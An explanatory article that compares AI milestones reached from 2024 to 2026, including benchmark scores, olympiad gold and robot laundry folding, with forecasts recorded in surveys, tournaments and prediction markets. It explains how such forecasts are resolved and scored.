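# AI milestones of 2024 to 2026 compared with earlier forecasts

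## How a forecast about AI is compared with what happened

Between 2024 and 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems reached milestones for which people had recorded forecasts years before. They won medals in school mathematics olympiads, matched the best entrants at programming contests, scored at expert level on science examinations and, in 2026, proved famous open conjectures. Most of the forecasts date from 2021 to 2023 and come from forecasting tournaments, surveys of AI researchers, and websites where anyone may enter a prediction. Comparing them with what happened can test the common belief that AI milestones keep arriving earlier than forecast. The belief might hold across the whole record, or mainly for the cases people remember. If it does hold, a further question is whether it gives any reason to expect much more powerful AI sooner.

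AI progressed faster than forecast in mathematics and more slowly in folding laundry. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, had 89 superforecasters, who had proven accurate in earlier tournaments, and 80 specialists in the subjects at issue. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance that by early 2022 a robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that in late 2026 a robot from the French start-up Gobano Robotics folded towels at 68% of a human worker's rate, by the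 company's own figures.

### Three forms of forecast

Some forecasts, including the olympiad ones, give a probability that a milestone will arrive by a certain date. The outcome is 1 if the milestone arrives by then and 0 if it doesn't, so any probability in between will differ from the outcome, and one case is not enough to judge whether it was a good estimate.

Other forecasts give a median date, by which a forecaster or group thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. Many of the best-known median dates for AI come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI researchers answered in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe how they combined the answers of 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90%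 chance of arriving. The other half estimated the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. The group's median date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, and a milestone counts as early or late depending on whether it arrives before or after that date.

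The two ways of asking produce different curves, though in principle they should produce the same one. In 2023, researchers who named years put an even chance of machines outdoing people at every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 answers for the think tank Rethink Priorities. In that survey, researchers who named years saw an even chance of an AI-composed top-forty song within 10 years, while those asked for a probability at 10 years said 27.5%. A critic who uses only one set of answers can therefore make the profession's forecasts look too early or too late. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate and weight them equally. Levermore used only the answers that named years, which include the laundry forecast.

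Forecasters can also fix the date and predict a score on a benchmark, a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to grade AI systems. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviews such forecasts for MATH, a collection of contest problems, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Forecasters spread probability over the possible scores, then check where the actual score falls in that distribution. In the first year, actual performance fell far into the upper tail, which means the forecasters had considered such fast progress unlikely.

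A forecast of a score on a set date can be checked on that date, whether progress was fast or slow. If a forecast instead gives 2040 as the median date for a milestone, reaching the milestone next year would show that the forecast was too late, but nobody can call it too early before 2040. Until the milestone is reached or 2040 passes, the question is unresolved and missing from any count of outcomes.

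### Why an early arrival proves little by itself

If a group's forecasts are well calibrated, about half of its milestones will arrive before their median dates, so one early arrival is little evidence that the forecasts were too late. If the milestones were also independent, seven or more out of ten would arrive early about 17% of the time, and nine or more about 1% of the time. But AI milestones are not independent. One advance in training methods can bring forward success in mathematics, programming and science examinations together, so ten early arrivals may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

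The probability a forecast gave to what happened matters more than how far off its median was. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI a 10% chance of writing simple, readable Python programs within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. Levermore judged that AI could do this by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey and at least three and a half years ahead of the median. A straight line between the 3-year and 10-year points puts the probability at 30% by then, so the early result was much less surprising than Olympiad gold, which had a forecast probability of 2.3%.

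### Resolution

Someone also has to judge what happened against criteria written in advance. This judgment is called the question's resolution, and small differences in the criteria can change it. The forecasting platform Metaculus asked about one particular prize in *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize be won?* (2023). Separate Metaculus questions ask when a publicly available language model will reach olympiad gold and when an open-source system will. In mid-2025, the forecast dates for those two were January and June 2026, about five months apart. The laundry question depends on the words "as fast", because *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), from the robot company Sunday, reports 99.1% success at folding clothes in unfamiliar homes, but at a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment.

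ESPAI has no appointed judge, so anyone who scores it must decide which tasks AI has achieved. Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey by February 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. Levermore estimated that the surveyed researchers had expected about nine by then. Their forecasts look about right if the count is 10, but a more generous judge who counted 15 would find that they had badly underestimated AI.

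### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 20% of the things they give a 20% chance happen. A single forecast isn't enough to assess calibration, and a short list gives only a rough idea. The 2016 researchers gave 20 of the tasks probabilities between 10% and 49%, and Levermore ruled that six of them (30%) had happened. Of the seven tasks they put between 50% and 89%, he ruled that three (43%) had happened. The second figure looks low, but with only seven tasks, one more success would have raised it to 57%.

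The Brier score attaches a number to each forecast. For a single question it is the squared gap between the stated probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N questions it is the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an AI winning olympiad gold, which happened, so their forecast scores (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. The worst possible score is 1, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

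| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Levermore gives three reference points for scores averaged over many questions: 0 for a forecaster who is always completely confident and right, 0.25 for one who answers 50% every time, and 0.33 for one who picks probabilities at random.

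Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters get the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 10% and says 10% can expect a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, which is 0.09. Saying 0% raises the expected score to 0.10, and saying 30% raises it to 0.13. The score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration alone does not. Suppose half of a set of events happen. A forecaster who answers 50% for every event is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another who answers 90% or 10% for each event, and is right nine times in ten, is just as well calibrated and scores 0.09.

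A single score of 0.95 does not show that a forecaster has bad judgement. If a forecaster's 2.3% forecasts are calibrated, about one in 43 comes true and scores 0.95, the rest score close to 0, and the average is about 0.02. If several such events happened out of a few dozen, that would be reason to suspect bad judgement. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If the superforecasters had given a probability 23 times smaller, 0.1%, they would have scored 0.998, only slightly worse than 0.95.

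A forecaster's average score also depends heavily on which questions are in the set. In the XPT, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not occur. An average score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of another forecaster or a simple rule on the same questions.

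### Feasible and publicly done

ESPAI respondents forecast when a task would become feasible for AI, not when AI would first do it. Grace and colleagues define a task as feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a ...", whether or not the lab would choose to. Outsiders can't observe feasibility directly. A public success proves that a task is feasible, but it may come most of a year after the task became feasible if a lab starts at once, and much later if no lab cares about the task or if one succeeds and doesn't announce it. A task with no public success may therefore still be feasible.

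Six and a half years had passed since the 2016 survey, but Levermore allowed a year's grace and counted only the forecasts that fell due within five and a half. The grace year changes the result for three of the 32 tasks. One is telephone banking as good as a human operator's, which had a median forecast of six years and which, in Levermore's judgement, AI had not managed by February 2023. Because of the grace year, this task counts as not yet due rather than late.

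Another milestone is beating the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds. The researchers gave AI a 90% chance of doing this within six years, but it had not done this either. Levermore rounds each forecast down to the nearest probability that the researchers gave, so this one counts as a 50% forecast with the grace year, for a score of 0.25, and as a 90% forecast without it, for a score of 0.81.

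The allowance for a delay between a task becoming feasible and AI publicly doing it affects only verdicts of "late". If AI publicly did a task before the median date, the task was feasible by then, so the verdict of "early" holds with or without the allowance. A verdict of "late" is unreliable for about a year after the date, and for longer if no laboratory has attempted the task. For the laundry forecast, the verdict against the median date is "late" with or without the allowance, but the allowance extends the 90% date from mid-2026 to mid-2027.

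### High-level machine intelligence and transformative AI

The forecasts that people most want to check concern high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), ESPAI's term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told respondents to disregard work that requires being human, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. In aggregate, the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When asked a similar-sounding question, when every occupation would be fully automatable, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The gap of about 70 years, which Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain, is a reason to treat the 2047 date with caution.

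Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. It is defined by its effects, while HLMI is defined by its abilities, so either could arrive without the other. Even if machines could do every job, law or custom might keep them out of most jobs for years. AI that excelled at research but couldn't do plumbing might still transform the economy.

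Neither has arrived, so nobody can yet score the forecasts of them. Some related questions have nearer deadlines, though still years away. XPT superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities) exists. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's forecasts, only 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes.

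Only the milestone forecasts can be checked today. Using them to judge forecasts of HLMI or transformative AI requires assuming either that errors about the next few years carry over to forecasts about the next few decades, or that people who are right about the near term will also be right about the long term. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether good short-term forecasters are also good long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to use accuracy on the resolved questions to decide whose views of long-run risk deserved more trust. But the correlations between accuracy and concern about long-run risk were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants so far were about as worried as the least accurate.

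## Exam questions in mathematics and science

Exam questions suit forecasting because the answers are easy to mark. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of them, MATH and MMLU, consist of exam questions. The other two test computer vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can classify small pictures that someone has altered slightly to fool it.

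### The two exams

MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school contests. In an easy one, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different pairs he could choose (seven). The system has to produce the answer itself, and a program checks whether it matches the correct one. The best language model that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues tested in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) got 6.9% right. They also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%, making only arithmetic mistakes. These human scores are rough because they come from only six people working under a time limit.

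*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, scored 43.9%, and online workers with no specialist training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, using the scores of the top 5% of candidates in the real exams where they had them and educated guesses where they did not.

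### Bold forecasts that were too low

In the Hypermind contest, a result counted if a laboratory published it in a paper or announced it officially, even if the model stayed private. As Steinhardt explained in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022), a model could write out its working before answering but could not train on the test questions, and he would settle unclear cases himself. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years. With 60 to 70 participants, that came to about $20 per person for each yearly question.

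On MATH, the forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt, who helped create the dataset, found these numbers startlingly high. He wrote that he would be "super-impressed" by a score of 80%, which the forecasters' trend would reach in about 2028. He expected slower progress than the forecasters did, and according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, he believed that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

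The first deadline passed on 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | Predicted score | Actual score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The forecasters did reasonably well on the two vision benchmarks, where the results fell within their 90% ranges, though resistance to altered images improved more slowly than they expected. The results on the two exams fell outside their 90% ranges. They had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed even 20% on MATH, as Planned Obsolescence points out.

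However, the size of the 2022 MATH error depended on Google releasing Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on 30 June, the last day that counted. Until then, the best published score was still the original 6.9%, according to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022), the paper that describes Minerva. If Google had waited until July, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high, and the surprise would have come in the 2023 question, where the forecast was 21%.

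Better pay and better software might have reduced the forecasters' error on MATH, but probably not by much. The pay was low, and Hypermind's website limited how widely they could spread their probability. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a looser limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range, but he did not think it would have done the same for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, for a forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. They worked without the limit and gave only about a 25% chance that AI would score above 50.3% by then. AI reached that score in 2022.

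### What the forecasters missed

In August 2021 there was very little data to extrapolate from. The original MATH paper listed seven results, all between 3.0% and 6.9%, for versions of GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2. Because these results came from a single paper, they showed how scores changed with model size but not over time. As GPT-2 grew from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), its score rose from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases, so Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters, which is impractical. Fifteen months after that estimate, a version of Minerva scored 43.4% with 62 billion parameters, fewer than they had estimated by a factor of more than 10^24.

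"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" assumed in its estimate that the scaling trend would continue, and said that large gains would need new algorithms. This was right in the sense that Minerva's gains came mostly from new methods. The Hypermind forecasters gave too little probability to such methods arriving within a year.

Minerva's results show how much further training and repeated attempts each contributed. Lewkowycz and colleagues made Minerva by training all three sizes of PaLM, Google's general language model, further on technical text. They then had the largest version attempt each problem 64 times and the other two 256 times, and took each version's most common answer.

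| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Training on technical text mattered more than model size. The smallest Minerva, giving one answer per problem, outscored a PaLM model more than 60 times as large. For the largest Minerva, the extra training added about 25 points and the repeated attempts another 17. The training text contained 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly half from scientific preprints and half from web pages with formulas. Programs that collect web text for training had often removed mathematical notation, but Lewkowycz and colleagues kept it, so Minerva was trained on complete formulas.

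Minerva also wrote out its reasoning before giving an answer. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had found that models scored lower when they wrote out their steps first than when they answered at once, so a careful forecaster who read their paper would have found evidence against a technique that later worked. Taking the most common answer from repeated attempts works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and few to get it right, so correct answers tend to agree. The grading program checked only the final answer, so some of Minerva's correct answers may have followed from faulty reasoning.

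Forecasters could not have predicted this combination in detail, but they could have allowed for something like it. Scores on a new benchmark often jump soon after its release, when researchers first make a serious attempt at it. On LAMBADA, an older test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Given that precedent and how few methods anyone had tried on MATH, forecasters had good reason to give high scores more than a tiny probability.

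A model's size was also a poor predictor of its MMLU score. Gopher, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind, scored 60.0% in December 2021 with 280 billion parameters. In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5% with 70 billion parameters because of better training.

### The revised forecasts

After the first results, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023 and published them with his reasoning in July 2022. He and his research group spent about an hour on the exercise. For MATH, they began with the pace since 2021, about 2.9 points a month, which would have given 85% after another year. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first jump, so they assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. They also listed possible improvements, such as a better way of choosing among Minerva's answers, and estimated how many points each might add, which also gave 71%.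 Steinhardt put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%. The median forecast on Metaculus was 74%, and he raised his own median to 73% in response.

He based his MMLU forecast on the two best models. Chinchilla had the highest overall score, but Minerva did much better on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test. A model that matched Minerva on those subjects and Chinchilla on the rest would score 74.2%. He then added a year of further progress and arrived at a median forecast of 82%.

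The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts, so neither was a surprise. In *AI forecasting two years in* he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters had also revised their numbers, to medians of 64.1% and 72.5%. The MATH result was within their new range, but their MMLU forecast was far too low for a second time. It was even below the 74.2% that Steinhardt had calculated from existing models. One participant suggested that the website contributed to the low forecasts by displaying current scores, which may have lowered less informed forecasters' estimates.

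Steinhardt's success is modest evidence, because it consists of only two forecasts, each for about one year ahead, and he made both after Minerva had shown what was possible. Both results also came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and OpenAI trained it further to set the MATH record. The MATH team had a stronger method that added about 10 points, but Steinhardt excluded it because it used data that the rules did not allow. With that method, the score would have been about 80%, above his median instead of below it. Another system reached 84.3% within weeks of the deadline by running computer programs to help with the problems, but readers of his review disagreed about whether such tools should count.

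Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. By his estimate, about 11 points of the gain on MATH came from GPT-4 being larger, better trained and trained on more data, another 8 came from training it on its own correct step-by-step solutions, and using a smaller amount of specialised mathematical text lowered its score by about 1. He had listed most of these sources of improvement in advance, but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data and that a new model could be worse than the old one in some respects.

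He also changed his mind about experts. In 2022 he had guessed, mainly from his own expectations and informal conversations, that most AI researchers would have done even worse than Hypermind's forecasters. A year later he judged that the AI specialists in the XPT had forecast MATH and MMLU better than its superforecasters, whose numbers were too low. He suspected that people who volunteer forecasts are more often right, and that researchers think harder about a formal forecast than about a casual remark. If so, anecdotes about surprised researchers are poor evidence of what researchers would have predicted if asked for numbers.

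Longer-range forecasts from mid-2022 have had mixed results. The Metaculus crowd expected a MATH score of 83% in mid-2024 and 88% in mid-2025. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 scored 94.8% on MATH. That was 43 points above the original Hypermind forecast for mid-2025, nine months before that date, but only 7 points above the revised Metaculus forecast. Steinhardt had also made a forecast for mid-2024, with a median of 80.7% and a 5% chance of more than 97.5%, so a score of 94.8% would have been high but within his range.

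On MMLU, the Metaculus crowd expected 88% in mid-2024 and 93% in mid-2025. In September 2024, OpenAI reported 90.8% and 92.3% for its two o1 models, close to or slightly above a straight line between those forecasts. Two years after the large errors of 2022, forecasters who had seen the first jump were still somewhat too low on MATH but close to right on MMLU.

Some of that improvement was inevitable, because errors must shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100%. By September 2024, OpenAI considered MATH too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. Its problems come from public contests and many are available online, so later models may have been trained on some of them. A score of 94.8% in 2024 is therefore slightly weaker evidence of mathematical ability than the same score would have been in 2021.

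### Doctoral-level science questions

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, appeared in November 2023. David Rein and seven colleagues designed its multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics to be hard even for someone with a search engine. According to LabIndex, a website that catalogues benchmarks, people with doctorates in the relevant subject answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in hindsight. Skilled people from other fields got 34% with unrestricted web access, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Most published AI scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes as harder and higher-quality.

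AI surpassed doctoral experts on GPQA Diamond in September 2024, by OpenAI's comparison. OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3%, compared with 50.6% for its earlier model GPT-4o, though the improvement was uneven across subjects. The experts, whom OpenAI recruited itself, scored just under 70%, according to press coverage that Human Progress quotes in *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 |
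|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |

OpenAI cautioned that the result showed only that o1 was better than people with doctorates at some problems they should be able to solve, not that it was more capable in every respect.

The date when AI reached expert level on GPQA depends on which experts it is compared with. The experts who checked the questions for GPQA's creators scored 81.3% on the Diamond set, according to LabIndex, and o1 scored below that. By April 2026, when CodeSOTA's *Reasoning benchmarks* listed seven models at 89% or higher, AI was clearly above it. A forecasting question about "expert level" on GPQA could therefore have resolved in September 2024 or later, depending on its wording.

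In June 2026 the top score on GPQA Diamond was 94.1%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 93.5%. Scores have little room to rise, because about 8% of the questions may be faulty, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by LabIndex. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has moved the test to the "legacy" part of its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, along with later versions of MATH and MMLU, and now uses harder material in its main index. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the index with 70 scientific research tasks that models carry out on a computer, and replaced a general test called Humanity's Last Exam with a refined set of 1,000 of its questions.

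No forecast recorded here covers GPQA, so the common claim that progress on it was faster than forecast rests only on informal expectation. The Hypermind contest and the XPT collected their forecasts before GPQA existed. A later survey, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, asked about five benchmarks for 2025, but not GPQA. Without a stated probability or a median date, nobody can say whether the result came early, or by how much.

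Informal expectations also varied. When o1 came out, Andrew White, a chemist at the research organisation FutureHouse, said that observers had been disappointed by how little chatbots had improved at scientific work in the year and a half since GPT-4, and that o1 had changed this. Someone who formed a view during that period might well have been surprised by o1, while someone who had expected steady progress since GPT-4 might have thought it overdue.

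## Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

Several people and groups wrote down probabilities for olympiad gold three or four years in advance, unlike for GPQA. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students that began in 1959. Each country sends up to six contestants, who have two sessions of 4.5 hours to solve six problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. About half of the contestants win medals, and roughly one in ten wins gold. The score needed for gold varies with the difficulty of the problems, and was 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025.

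The olympiad is harder to mark than MATH because contestants have to write proofs. A program can check the final answers in MATH, but a mathematician has to read a proof to see whether each step follows from the last. Alternatively, an AI system can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. However, people have written far fewer formal proofs than ordinary ones, so there is less training data.

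### From silver to a perfect score

In July 2024 two AI systems together scored 28 points at the olympiad, one short of gold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). One of them, AlphaProof, writes its proofs in Lean. Google DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each. It trained on every proof it found, which prepared it for harder problems. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem at the olympiad, including one that only five of the 609 students solved. The other system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

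The systems had easier conditions than the students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest on variations of the problems it was trying to solve. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions under the official rules.

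A year later AI reached gold under conditions much closer to the students' own. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a version of Google's language model Gemini that read the official problems, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and kept to the 4.5-hour limit. The olympiad's coordinators marked its proofs by the criteria they use for students and gave it 35 points for solving five of the six problems. The model explored several possible solutions in parallel before settling on an answer. Google had trained it further on proofs and multi-step problems, and had given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on olympiad questions.

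OpenAI had announced the same score a few days earlier for an experimental model. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei describing two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad* reported that OpenAI had not officially entered. The company relied on former medallists to check the model's proofs, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores*.

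The official marking of Google's answers covered only the proofs. According to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, the organisers could not confirm how much computing power either company had used or whether people had stepped in.

Neither model was publicly available at the time. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on contests too recent to be in their training data, found that the models it tried scored below 40% on the same problems, compared with 83% for the two unreleased models.

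Even so, some close observers were not surprised. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that existing models had already shown most of the necessary ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the contest, solved one of the harder olympiad problems when allowed to submit the best of four attempts. In March 2025 the essay's author had also judged that small improvements would let models solve many of the problems in that year's American olympiad. Someone following the field in spring 2025 therefore had good reason to expect gold, but this evidence has no bearing on the forecasts of 2021 and 2022, when no such models existed.

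In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each announced that their AI had scored a perfect 42 points, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the olympiad's organisers marked its answers and that the rules forbade any human help. Seven of the 666 students also had perfect scores. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each, though the olympiad's graders did not mark his test.

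### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the dangers of advanced AI, had long disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive gradually or abruptly. In November 2021 they looked for a nearer event on which their forecasts would differ. Christiano published the result in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave an 8% probability that an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

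So neither of them expected it to happen. They staked credibility instead of money, and Christiano measured it in bits. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it twice the probability that a rival did gains one bit:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits, because both men thought that outcome likely. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's one-bit gain means that someone who had trusted the two equally should now give him twice as much weight as Christiano. Readers objected that this was far too large an update for a question neither man had spent long on, and Christiano agreed that a smaller one would be reasonable.

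Christiano also wrote down how an AI gold would change his views. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable very suddenly, from 30% to 50%. He would also take it as evidence that he was too sure of his forecasts in general, and as some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. He did not think it would show much about whether trends in AI can be extrapolated, because there was almost no trend for olympiad problems.

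Yudkowsky's comment under the post contains no such list. He stressed that he and Christiano settled on the olympiad only after he had named several economic events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years. A bet on one of those events would have tested their disagreement more directly, but they could not agree on one.

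Other readers doubted that gold would show much general ability. One, who had served on the jury of a similar contest in Romania, said that a specialised program could probably already solve most geometry problems, which would be worth 14 points in some years. By this reader's count, five of the six problems in 2015 were either easy or of kinds that suit such programs. An AI could therefore have won gold in a lucky year without being able to solve a problem that needed a new idea.

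In a 2025 comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, Christiano explained that his 8% rested mostly on the possibility that a theorem prover might win in a year when the gold threshold was 28 or lower. He had thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. The theorem prover scenario nearly happened in 2024, when AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 and the threshold was 29, though their three days of computing would have broken the bet's time limit anyway. In 2025, general language models won gold, which he had considered less likely. Even before that contest, he put four years of public progress in AI mathematics near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

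Christiano conceded the bet on gold to Yudkowsky. But Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four olympiads, and none did. He had specified in advance that number 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics. In those cases, number 3 would count. In 2024 AlphaProof solved number 6, but that was an algebra problem and number 3 was combinatorics, so number 3 counted, and AlphaProof did not solve it. In 2025 both Google's and OpenAI's models missed number 6, a combinatorics problem. The perfect scores came a year after the forecast had expired.

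Traders on Manifold were more optimistic than either man. In early 2022 one of them reported having bet the market's probability of an AI winning gold down from 58% to 40%. The probability was about 69% after the silver result of July 2024. In 2025, before the news of gold, it was 82% at one point and 45% at another. Traders doubted that AI could do combinatorics, or could finish in 4.5 hours when it had needed days the year before. After OpenAI's announcement the probability jumped to 93%.

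The market price of 40% was a better forecast than 8% or 16%, but it is weak evidence that the traders knew more. The trader who had pushed the price down complained that a bet would tie up the stake for years. Few people have a reason to correct a price they think is wrong if their stake would be tied up for that long.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT began four months after Christiano published the terms of the bet. The Forecasting Research Institute set it up partly to see whether people who disagreed about humanity's long-term risks could persuade one another.

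Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists. Members of the merged groups argued over the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive written arguments.

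Of the 80 specialists, 32 worked on AI. The rest worked on nuclear, biological or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may not be typical of their fields.

Four of the AI questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. Three were about benchmark scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The fourth was about olympiad gold. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

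| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

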